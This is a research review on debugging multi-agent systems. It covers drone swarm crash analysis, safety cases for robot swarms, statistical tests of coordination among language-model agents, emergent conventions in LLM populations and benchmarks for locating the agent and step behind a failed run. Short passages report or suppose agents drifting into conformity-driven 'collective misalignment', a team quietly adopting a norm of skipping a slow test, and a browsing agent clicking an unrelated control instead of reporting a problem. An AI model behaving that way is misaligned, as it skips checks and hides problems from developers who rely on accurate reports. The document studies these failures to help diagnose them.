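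A programmer would normally trace the obstacle's position through the code to see how it affected the drone's decision. Here the program combines that position with the positions of the other drones in tables of 500 by 500 numbers, and the result depends on all of them together. Jung and colleagues counted the links between variables in several swarm programs and found an average of about 1,693, plus 1,207 more for each drone. With ten drones the total is nearly 14,000, compared with about 2,000 in programs for a single drone.

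Swarmbug avoids this tracing by rerunning the flight with one surrounding object removed and measuring how much each drone's path changes. This change is the object's "degree of causal contribution". In the example, the moving obstacle had the largest effect, which was growing just before the crash while the other drones' effects competed with it. The tool then varies the swarm program's settings to see which ones strengthen or weaken that trend. It found that doubling either the distance at which drones sense objects or the desired distance between drones would prevent the crash.

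Next, the tool tests each candidate in many variations of the scenario, such as different starting positions, until no new behaviour appears or time runs out. After 20 hours, the longer sensing distance had passed 3,880 tests and the wider spacing 1,211, with no failures. Finally, the tool ranks the candidates by how little they alter the causal contributions in the original flight. The longer sensing distance ranked first because the wider spacing produces a visibly larger diamond.

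Jung and colleagues evaluated Swarmbug on four existing swarm programs. The highest-ranked fix in each case doubled the original value of a setting.

| Program | Setting | Change | Successful missions in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | sensing distance | 0.3 to 0.6 | 4,199 of 4,199 |
| Swarmlab | r0 | 10 to 20 | 4,508 of 4,537 |
| Fly-by-logic | C | 50 to 100 | 4,808 of 4,901 |
| Howard's | obstacle constant | 1,000 to 2,000 | 5,697 of 6,311 |

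The paper reports seven valid fixes, and seven changes succeeded in at least 90% of tests. Its introduction states that the swarm programs' developers confirmed all the bugs and fixes, but the results section reports such confirmation for only three of the four programs.

Some of these fixes were unreliable or had side effects. The one for Howard's program still failed in about a tenth of the tests. Another fix for Adaptive Swarm succeeded in 96% of them, but it often made the drones stall or fly backwards when they noticed an obstacle, even one far away. The test measured only whether the mission succeeded, so Jung and colleagues discovered this by looking at the flights. Doubling the spacing between drones, which never failed in the four-drone example, succeeded in only 88% of tests in the main evaluation.

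Jung and colleagues also flew six small drones in a laboratory. The drones finished the mission safely with the sensing distance set to 0.6. For comparison, the researchers picked a distance of 0.4 by hand. This setting passed 200 simulated runs without a crash, but two of the real drones collided when flown with it.

Even if the simulation had been perfect, 200 successes in a row would have been compatible with a crash rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Real flight also added jitter, which Jung and colleagues think may have come from aerodynamics and noise. The safe flight with Swarmbug's value is encouraging, but one flight can't establish a crash rate.

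Removing one object at a time can also miss a cause. If two obstacles would each have forced a drone off course, removing either one changes little, so both seem unimportant. A search for a single faulty agent in the two-server example would fail for a similar reason. A more thorough tool would also remove objects in pairs or larger groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

Swarmbug also takes work to set up. For a swarm of ground vehicles, identifying 38 configuration variables and 5 thresholds and changing 152 lines of code took about ten hours. Someone has to supply the list of variables, and Swarmbug can't identify a variable missing from that list as the cause of a bug.

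Later work uses the same measure to look for bugs before they cause a reported failure. The thesis *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* combines Swarmbug with a fuzz tester, which runs a program on many varied inputs to try to make it fail. The causal measure guides the search for logical flaws. *RSFuzz* (2024) criticises this kind of fuzzing for its low precision and heavy computation, and proposes another way to look for logical vulnerabilities in robot swarms.

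### Building a safety case for a swarm

Swarmbug starts from a crash that has already happened, at least in simulation, but an operator who wants to use robots around the public needs a safety case beforehand. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that existing robotics standards cover the safety of individual robots but not swarm-level hazards. They adapted guidance on the safety of machine learning into a safety process for swarms with emergent behaviour.

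The process has six stages, in which developers define the scope of the safety case, write safety requirements, specify the data and test conditions, design the behaviour, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces evidence for a written argument that the swarm is safe, and developers return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

The example swarm of robots stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. Its requirements replace vague worries about the group with measurable limits. In a day without faults, the swarm must have no collisions at more than 0.5 metres per second. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary away from the delivery site at any time, so that they don't block the way. Other requirements cover faults. For example, motor trouble in half the robots must not raise the number of stationary robots by 10% or more. For debugging, such a list partly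 makes up for the lack of a specification for the group.

Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend different methods for different requirements. The effect of a broken wheel is easier to test physically or in simulation than to model formally, while a probabilistic model suits the limit on stationary robots. Suppose, for example, that each of 20 robots is stationary 9% of the time, independently of the others. The average is below the limit, but two stationary robots make 10%, which breaks the rule, and at least two will be stationary about 55% of the time. A developer could calculate this with a probabilistic model but would miss it by checking only the average.

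A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues used a 3D simulator to validate all but one of them. The simulated space was a copy of their laboratory, which measures 4 metres by 4 metres and is very small for some of the requirements. For example, robots must move at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. If a visitor stands in the middle of this room, every point in it is within 3 metres, so a test couldn't show whether a fast robot slows down in time as it approaches.

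Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked through the whole process on an example, so AERoS mainly proposes how to gather evidence rather than providing it. They also expect differences between the tests and everyday use. Developers are to log the differences they anticipate, then test the real robots in realistic settings where someone can shut down the whole swarm.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) builds on the AERoS requirements and criticises earlier formal models of swarms for not using data from actual simulations. The criticism is fair because a model checker, which examines every state a model can reach, can calculate the chance that too many robots stop at once, but the result is useful only if the model has a realistic figure for the chance that a single robot stops. Simulation data can supply that figure, although any mistakes in the simulation will then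 also affect the model checker's results.

### What simulation leaves out

In all these studies, simulation lets a developer repeat a run with one change, which real systems seldom allow. If a crash then disappears, that is good evidence that the change prevented it in the simulated system. To apply this finding to the real system, the developer has to assume that the simulation includes everything that matters there.

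That assumption is hard to check. Polack, Andrews and colleagues, writing about simulations in biology and medicine, argue that inadequate scientific rigour has limited the value of agent-based simulations. Simulators can also have bugs, so when a simulated swarm misbehaves, the fault may lie in the swarm or in the simulator.

Some evidence suggests that simulators are realistic enough to reproduce many bugs. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues ask in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* whether simulation can detect robotics bugs early, and Jung and colleagues cite their finding that it can reproduce most bugs in autonomous systems. But reproducing a known bug is easier than finding a new one, because the developer can learn from the failure report which conditions to simulate. Running more simulations doesn't help if they all leave out the condition that causes the failure. If disturbed air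 caused the two real drones to collide, another 2,000 simulated flights in still air would probably have gone well too.

Open environments are harder still, since they contain people and agents that the developer doesn't control. One response is to restrict where the system may operate. The coat-carrying robots may work only on dry, smooth floors and where people carry devices that let the robots locate them. The device requirement is the one that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not validate in simulation. At an event with 10,000 visitors, somebody is likely to leave their device behind. Software agents on the internet can meet other people's agents, whose rules the developer may not know and so may be unable to simulate accurately.

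Tests also go out of date when the agents change. Nascimento and colleagues suggest training the street lights in simulation and then copying the finished neural networks to physical lights. If the lights kept learning in the street, their networks would no longer be the ones that were tested. AERoS does not cover robots that learn individually, though Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using the original machine-learning guidance for them. Developers can repeat their tests after every update if they know about it. With language-model agents, the supplier may change the model without any change to the developer's code, and the randomness in the model's replies makes it harder to repeat tests under controlled conditions.

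## Experiments that measure whether a group has structure of its own

Developers who simulate a drone swarm can at least read the drones' program, but with language-model agents an investigator may have only a record of what each agent did. Some researchers have therefore developed statistical tests of whether such a record comes from an organised group or from agents that merely work side by side. They have tried these tests in experiments where they controlled the task, the prompts and what each agent could see.

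### Information that agents hold jointly

Many of these tests use information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If knowing X does not reduce the uncertainty about Y, the mutual information is 0.

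Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is the parity of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. After seeing only one bit, the odds on the outcome are still even, so each bit alone gives 0 bits of information about it. Both bits together determine the outcome and give 1 bit. This is synergy, information that several agents' states give jointly and no single one gives alone. Redundancy is information that each agent gives separately, and unique information comes from only one agent.

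| Outcome | First bit alone | Second bit alone | Both bits | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two random bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergy |
| The value of two bits that always match | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundancy |
| The first bit, when the second is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique |

Most real cases are mixtures, and the amount of each component depends on the definition used. If the outcome is 1 only when both random bits are 1, each bit alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the outcome, and both together give 0.811. These figures provide only three equations for four unknowns (redundancy, synergy and each agent's unique information), so they can't determine the amounts. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-agent figures, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026)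 works through the same case with a stricter definition of synergy, which is how much one could learn about the outcome from a signal that reveals nothing about either bit alone. This gives 0.311 bits of synergy.

### Guessing a hidden number

The most detailed test of this kind on language-model agents is in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), which uses a game that Goldstone and colleagues devised for people. In each round, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many others are playing.

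If every agent plays the same sensible strategy, the group usually fails. Suppose the target is 133 and each agent guesses the middle of the remaining range. All ten guess 25, and their total of 250 is too high. They then guess 12 (too low), 18 (too high), 15 (too high), 13 (too low) and 14 (too high), which leaves no numbers to try. Ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can't reach 133 unless some agents guess differently from others. Seven could guess 13 and three could guess 14, for example, but the agents have no way to agree on who should guess which number.

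Riedl tested each of three prompts on 200 groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to start with the midpoint strategy. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt also asked each agent to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing and complement the group. Any roles that formed under this prompt were therefore partly a result of its instructions, although it did not assign roles to particular agents.

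### The tests and the shuffles

Riedl recorded each guess as its difference from an equal share of the target. With a target of 133, an equal share is 13.3, so a guess of 15 counts as +1.7. The sum of these differences is the group error, V. Riedl then reduced every value in each series to either high or low.

The pairwise test measures how much synergy two agents' current states have about the pair's joint state in the next round. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. This test can't detect synergy that involves three or more agents, but it doesn't require a variable that describes the whole group.

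The whole-minus-parts test asks whether the group error predicts its own next value better than the agents do separately. The score is

I(V now; V next) − [I(agent 1 now; V next) + … + I(agent 10 now; V next)].

A score above zero counts as evidence of synergy of any order.

For the triplet test, Riedl measured I<sub>3</sub>, the information that three agents together give about the next group error. Riedl then subtracted the information given by the most informative pair among them to get G<sub>3</sub>, the gain from the third agent, and took the median of each measure over all 120 triplets.

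High scores can arise by chance, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled records. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the round's total but destroys lasting differences between agents, such as one agent's habit of guessing high. The other shuffle disturbs the order in time. According to the main text, it keeps each agent's own dynamics and breaks the alignment between agents, but according to the appendix, it keeps each round intact and rearranges short blocks of rounds.

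Rearranging whole rounds also destroys each agent's own habits over time, so a group can score higher than its shuffled data even if its members don't influence each other. Riedl partly addressed this by removing time trends from the data and, in some analyses, by comparing the groups with simulated agents that mechanically followed the midpoint strategy.

### What the groups did

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

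| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole minus parts above zero | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| I<sub>3</sub> above zero | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p < 0.001 |
| G<sub>3</sub> | slightly positive (p = 0.026) | about zero | about zero |

The whole-minus-parts result is weaker than its p-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, and the evidence comes from pooling the groups. After Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the typical shuffled score, the median was about 0.07 bits, and more than a quarter of the groups were below zero.

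The pairwise result depends on how the data are analysed. Riedl's main text reports synergy under all three prompts, but the appendix gives p = 0.099 for the third prompt after correction. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed time trends, the plain and persona groups passed the test, but the third group did not (p = 0.991). Only the third group passed in the comparison with simulated midpoint players (p = 0.025), which Riedl considers stricter.

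The pairwise test can find synergy between agents that have no contact, which is one reason to prefer a strict baseline. Suppose two agents each hold a random bit and keep it for the next round. Their joint next state contains 2 bits, and each agent provides only its own bit, so the pair provides no information beyond what the agents provide separately. But both definitions of redundancy that Riedl uses compare only the amount of information, not its content, so they count 1 bit as shared. This leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit counts as synergy. Agents with steady habits could therefore produce a positive score.

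I<sub>3</sub> differed most clearly between the prompts. Three agents' guesses helped to predict the next group error only when agents were prompted to think about the others. The third agent's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so Riedl concludes that these groups relied on alignment between pairs. These groups also had the most lasting differences between agents, according to a separate statistical model that tested whether each agent needed its own average or trend. Which personas a group received made no detectable difference.

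GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often under all three prompts, so better coordination scores did not bring a clear gain in performance. Synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success in combination (p = 0.014), but neither did alone. Riedl also estimated that the third prompt improved performance indirectly by increasing synergy, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.053).

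Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Each cell below lists the plain, persona and third prompts in that order.

| Model | Success rate | Pairwise synergy (p) | Whole minus parts (p) | Groups with lasting differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 0.252, 0.020, 0.061 | 0.011, 0.233, 0.068 | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.110, 0.012, 0.200 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.006 | 68%, 77%, 86% |
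| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.006, 0.193, 0.003 | 0.215, <0.001, <0.001 | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | <0.001 for all | 0.052, 0.010, <0.001 | 89%, 94%, 97% |

With the smallest model, agents differed in at least 80% of groups, yet most groups swung between too high and too low until the game ended. Differences between agents therefore aren't enough to prevent these swings. In the triplet results pooled over groups, the third agent added information in the three larger models but not in GPT-4.1, and I<sub>3</sub> was significant for every model except Qwen3.

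The scores did not show the cause of Qwen3's result or how to remedy it, but Riedl found a likely cause by reading the agents' reasoning. An agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, overlook that the other agents' guesses had changed, decide that no whole number was left, and reread the instructions in a loop. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once.

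### Perfect alignment and negative scores

The whole-minus-parts score can be misleading when a group's members act alike. Suppose three agents all hold the same bit, which switches between 0 and 1 every round. The group variable is their shared value, and it provides 1 bit of information about its own next value. Each agent also provides that same information, so the score is 1 − 3 = −2, although the group is perfectly aligned. By contrast, if two agents' bits look random separately but their parity switches every round, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

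The two-server example from earlier is an extreme case. All 100 agents swing between the servers together, so any one agent's choice predicts where everybody goes next. If the group variable is the server in use, the score is 1 − 100 = −99. An operator who took a negative score to mean that nothing was happening at the group level would miss the swing. The same problem may explain why Riedl's most aligned groups had the weakest whole-minus-parts result.

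*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction. With n agents, the original score subtracts the information shared by all agents n times over, so the correction adds it back n − 1 times. The three copies then score −2 + 2 = 0, as they should because they have no synergy. The correction raised the score of a simulated flock of ten agents circling rigidly from −1.39 to 0.66, and the average score of recorded schools of ten real fish from −0.01 to 0.98.

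These positive scores also need care, because the correction depends on how one defines redundancy. The simple emergence criteria need no such definition, which *Greater than the parts* (2021) counts as an advantage. Sas and colleagues set redundancy equal to the smallest single-agent figure, a rule they defend as reasonable for data with a bell-shaped distribution. This rule can overstate redundancy, and the correction multiplies the error by n − 1. For the two agents that keep their own bits, with the pair of bits as the group variable, the uncorrected score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be, but the corrected score is 1.

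### Choosing the variable and collecting enough data

A test that uses a group variable can only find structure that the variable reflects. In the two-server example, the total number of jobs left waiting is 40 at the end of every round. A constant has no entropy, so a test based on this total would find no information, while the difference between the queues would reveal the swing. The group error was a natural choice for Riedl because the game has a numerical target, and Riedl also tried a variable derived statistically from the guesses. The choice is less obvious for a team that writes software, because the number of passing tests might be stable while the agents keep overwriting each other's work.

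Riedl warns that sorting guesses into only two levels, high and low, may also blur roles and inflate the synergy scores. The group error is calculated from the exact guesses, so it may predict its own future using details that the two labels leave out.

Short records cause a different problem, because they inflate estimates of shared information. Suppose an analyst tosses four unrelated coins in each of 20 rounds and estimates probabilities from the observed frequencies. On average, one coin will seem to give about 0.04 bits of information about another, and three coins together will seem to give about 0.3 bits about the fourth. The true figure is 0 in both cases. The error grows with the number of possible combinations of outcomes, so tests of larger coalitions need much more data. Riedl reduced the error by grouping the data into two levels, adding small artificial counts to every combination,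 and subtracting the typical score of shuffled records.

Successful groups stop early, so failing groups have longer records and more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds when relating synergy to success, and adjusted for the 23% of groups that finished before then.

### Should synergy define emergence?

Riedl and Rosas want claims of emergence in AI to meet a common standard. They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They say researchers should state what they treat as the parts, which outcome and time lag they chose, how they define redundancy, and what kind of shuffled data they compared their results with. Researchers should also try alternatives to these choices, check their software on simple cases with known answers, such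 as parity, and treat a negative whole-minus-parts score as inconclusive.

These reporting rules are sensible and would expose most of the problems above. The definition is harder to accept for debugging. The 100 agents that swing between two servers are redundant and have no synergy, so their behaviour would not count as emergent, even though no agent's rule specifies a swing. Nor would the behaviour of copies of one language model that all make the same mistake. An operator would want to know about both cases, so a monitor should measure redundancy as well as synergy.

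Riedl and Rosas reply to critics that simpler measures remain useful and that their framework mainly clarifies what those measures capture. They also distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, showing what causes it, controlling it and predicting it. Riedl's experiment goes beyond detection because the prompts were assigned at random, which supports the claim that the prompts changed the groups' coordination. Riedl and Rosas still caution that joint patterns in behaviour don't prove that the underlying mechanism involves several agents at once.

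None of these scores can show which role an agent plays. Mutual information stays the same when the labels "high" and "low" are swapped, so a pair in which agent 1 guesses high and agent 2 guesses low gets the same score as a pair with the roles reversed. Investigators need other evidence to determine who leads or which norm the group follows.

### Leaders among learning agents

In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target, and looked directly for leaders among them. Each agent had its own neural network and could observe the positions and speeds of the other two. The rewards did not assign roles. Agents earned points for pushing the box and moving it closer to the target, and lost points for collisions.

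For each pair of agents, Chen and colleagues calculated how much one agent's action would change if the other's state changed slightly. An agent's score is the others' total sensitivity to it minus its total sensitivity to them, and they call the agent with the highest score the leader. Suppose agents 2 and 3 have sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.4 to agent 1, and agent 1 has sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.1 to them. Agent 1 then scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The three agents' scores always add up to zero.

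In one run with the target at the top left, agent 1 led for the first 12 steps, while the team pushed the box straight up. Agent 2 led for the next 26 steps, while the team moved the box between two obstacles, and agent 1 led again on the way to the target. When the target was at the top right, agent 3 led in the middle phase instead. Chen and colleagues then retrained the team from six random starting points for each of three layouts. With the target at the top left, agent 1 led throughout in three of the six cases, and the leader changed in the other three. So a developer can't assume that a hierarchy found in one trained team will appear in another trained with the same code on the same task.

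Chen and colleagues conclude that hierarchies emerged, but they count any difference between two agents' scores as a hierarchy, and three agents will hardly ever have exactly equal scores. They don't compare the trained agents with untrained ones, which might also show a ranking. The changes in leadership that match the phases of the task are better evidence of structure than the ranking itself.

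An agent can also be sensitive to a teammate without following it. It may react strongly because it is trying to avoid a collision, in which case the supposed leader is more like an obstacle. The paper also partly attributes changes of leader during a run to learning, but the networks had finished training before the runs it analysed. The agents' changing positions are a simpler explanation.

The method needs access to the agents' networks. Developers who use a language model through an API could approximate it by changing one message, rerunning the agent that receives it several times and comparing the replies.

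### Conventions and collective bias

Norms are easier to study when researchers know in advance what the agents have to agree on. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used populations of 24 agents, all running the same language model. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention a wider population.

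With all four models, the whole population eventually settled on one letter. The winning letter varied between runs, though some letters won much more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues ruled out list order as the cause of this bias by shuffling the list for every choice. In two of the models, populations showed a significant preference among the ten letters even though single agents without memory showed none.

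To find out how this happens, they reduced the list to the letters Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in the second, neither significantly different from half. By the third, they chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next in only 45%. As M became more common, agents met it more often and had more success with it.

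Flint Ashery and colleagues write that this collective bias is not easily deduced from isolated agents. But the bias comes from how a single agent responds to its memory, so testing one agent with every possible history could reveal it. An agent that remembers five interactions has 1,024 possible full histories when there are two letters. With ten letters it has 10 billion, so running the population becomes more practical.

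They also tested how firmly a population held to its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everybody ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents, so a convention that looks stable in the record may still change.

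In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the game itself pushes agents towards agreement, because two agents that choose the same word then narrow their choices to it. They also suspect that the models recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that sticking to a successful word can hinder wider agreement, because different pairs start with different words. When they asked the models about the game, every reply described a game between two players, not a population. They add that a memorised outcome would not explain why small minorities could overturn an established convention.

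The reply is convincing about the bias and the reversals, but less so about agreement itself, which is to be expected when every agent earns points for matching. Whether a tendency came from training or from the game matters little to someone debugging the population, as long as nobody chose the resulting norm.

Later studies suggest that the effect also occurs in other set-ups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify a model's individual biases, introduce new ones or override its preferences. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which studied opinions instead of letters, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as populations increased from 20 to 500 agents.

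In the letter game, a table of choices shows the convention, because each agent decides only which letter to pick. A team of software agents could develop a norm about almost anything, such as skipping a slow test or leaving a certain file to one member. Counting choices would reveal that norm only if someone had thought to record the relevant choice.

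## Benchmarks for finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a team of language models gives a wrong answer, its developers have to find out which agent went wrong, and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The log may contain dozens of steps, and the mistake that caused the failure can look harmless when it happens. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of such teams, describes how an invented fact or a misrouted message can pass through several rounds of interaction and set off further errors that hide the original one. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well different methods find the original mistake. These benchmarks are collections of failed runs, each labelled with the cause of the failure.

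### What counts as the cause

Most benchmarks ask for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In the notation of Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, this is roughly

decisive step = min{i : the run succeeds if one corrects the action at step i and lets it continue}.

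Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the moment at which failure becomes inevitable:

inevitable step = min{t : every possible continuation after step t fails}.

In both cases, the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) allows for several faulty agents. Its answer is a set of entries (a, S, M), where a is a faulty agent, S is the set of its faulty steps and M is the set of its failure types, such as skipping a required check.

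These definitions can disagree even about a very short run. Suppose that a team has to find a town's population in 2020. The searcher gets the figure right 60% of the time, and the verifier catches and corrects half of its mistakes, so the team succeeds 80% of the time. This run fails:

| Step | What happens | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks for the population in 2020 | 80% |
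| 2 | The searcher reports the figure for 2010 | 50% |
| 3 | The verifier approves the figure | 0% |
| 4 | A program submits the approved figure | 0% |

Correcting step 2 would have saved the run, so the searcher made the decisive error. But failure was not yet inevitable, because the verifier could still have caught the mistake. It became inevitable at step 3, which makes the verifier responsible under the other definition. A set can include both agents. (Only mistakes count as candidates. Otherwise one could always blame the planner for not telling the searcher which table to use.)

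Chen and colleagues chose their definition with such cases in mind, and they hold a later agent responsible for missing an error if its job was to check for errors. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another attribution method, instead prompts the model to pick the earlier step when a later one only repeats or passes on a mistake. One benchmark can therefore mark a method's answer wrong when another would mark it correct.

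Taken literally, "every possible continuation" is also too strict for language models, because an agent nearly always has a tiny chance of noticing the problem at the last moment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the chance of success after each step by restarting the agent from there many times. A step's share of the blame is the drop in that chance, divided by the chance at the start. In the example, the searcher's share is 30/80, or 37.5%, and the verifier's is 62.5%. The paper's "point of no return" is the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested.

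### The first taxonomy and the first benchmark

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts these systems' failures into 14 types. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), the types were derived from 150 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the taxonomy as covering more than 1,600 traces, and reports that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws do as much harm as individual models' errors.

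A failure type describes what went wrong in a run without showing that it caused the run to fail. Cemri and colleagues observed that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs, so finding that an agent skipped a check is weak evidence that this caused the run to fail.

The Who&When benchmark (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can identify the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialists. The tasks are questions that require web searches and other tools. Several annotators read the logs independently and then settled their differences by discussion. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the annotators were unsure about 15–30% of the labels and initially disagreed about roughly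 20%.

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log in one prompt and ask which agent and step caused the failure. Liao and colleagues report that this finds the right agent in 48% of the Magentic-One runs and 60% of the CaptainAgent runs, but the right step in only 5% and 16%. Picking a step at random would be right 4% and 19% of the time, so the model was slightly worse than chance at finding the step in the CaptainAgent runs.

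Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to the prompt. When they numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines, the step accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%. They also re-examined 29 of the runs and found the label doubtful in 14. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. The groups are small, but the size of the gap suggests that many answers were marked wrong because the label was doubtful.

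The doubtful cases had overlapping causes. In nine of them, the team had tried several plans in turn, and each plan had its own mistake. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, the problem arose from the interaction between two agents. For example, an orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

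### Larger benchmarks and fuller records

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing failures on purpose. *AgenTracer* (2025) labelled its dataset, TracerTraj, by replaying failed runs with corrections and by planting faults. In 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. They replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. Exact replay matters because regenerating the whole run may also change the part before the planted error.

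Planted errors also have drawbacks. *DeFA* (2026) points out that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, so knowing which error was planted does not always establish what caused the failure. The files can also reveal where the error was planted, so *BLADE* (2026) removes the data that does this before its tests. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

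On TracerTraj, Jiang and colleagues report 81% accuracy for the agent and 63% for the step. They trained their model on labelled runs and tested it on naming one agent and one step, although their definition allows sets. Putting the whole log into one prompt gave 60% and 21% on the same runs, so the benchmark is not simply easier than Who&When. These results don't show whether the trained model would do as well on an unfamiliar team.

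Chen and colleagues still used natural failures in their benchmark, TraceElephant, but recorded more about each one. The benchmark has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose modules they treat as separate components. Three experienced developers labelled the runs. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

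Who&When mostly records each agent's outputs. TraceElephant also includes each agent's inputs and the team's prompts, tools and design. The table gives the accuracy of a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps and was given the correct answer to the task.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the team's design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
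| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Logging agents' inputs helps to attribute failures because outputs show only the order of events. When a writer agent fails to use a correct figure, it is at fault if it received the figure but not if the orchestrator never passed it on, and its output can look identical in both cases. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from output-only logs.

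Even with full records, early mistakes were hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for errors in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until several agents have acted on it.

Withholding the correct answer to the task reduced accuracy to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. But in *AgenTracer*, one model's accuracy on mathematical tasks fell from 51% to 46% when it was given the answer. The model may have focused on the first number that differed from the answer instead of looking for where the reasoning went wrong.

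### From dependency graph to counterfactual check

Liao and colleagues compared 11 methods on Who&When, and their own method, EMFA, ranked first at finding the step that caused the failure. None of the methods was given the correct answer. CHIEF, in the table, is an earlier method that also organises the log into a graph.

| Method | Magentic-One runs (agent, step) | CaptainAgent runs (agent, step) |
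|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0%, 4.2% | 29.1%, 19.1% |
| Whole log in one prompt | 48.3%, 5.2% | 59.5%, 15.9% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8%, 20.7% | 63.7%, 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4%, 29.3% | 68.8%, 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1%, 32.8% | 66.7%, 50.0% |

EMFA first has a language model write down what a correct answer requires, given only the question. It then searches backwards through the last five steps for the latest one that answers the question. In the population example this is step 4, where the submitted figure is visibly for the wrong year.

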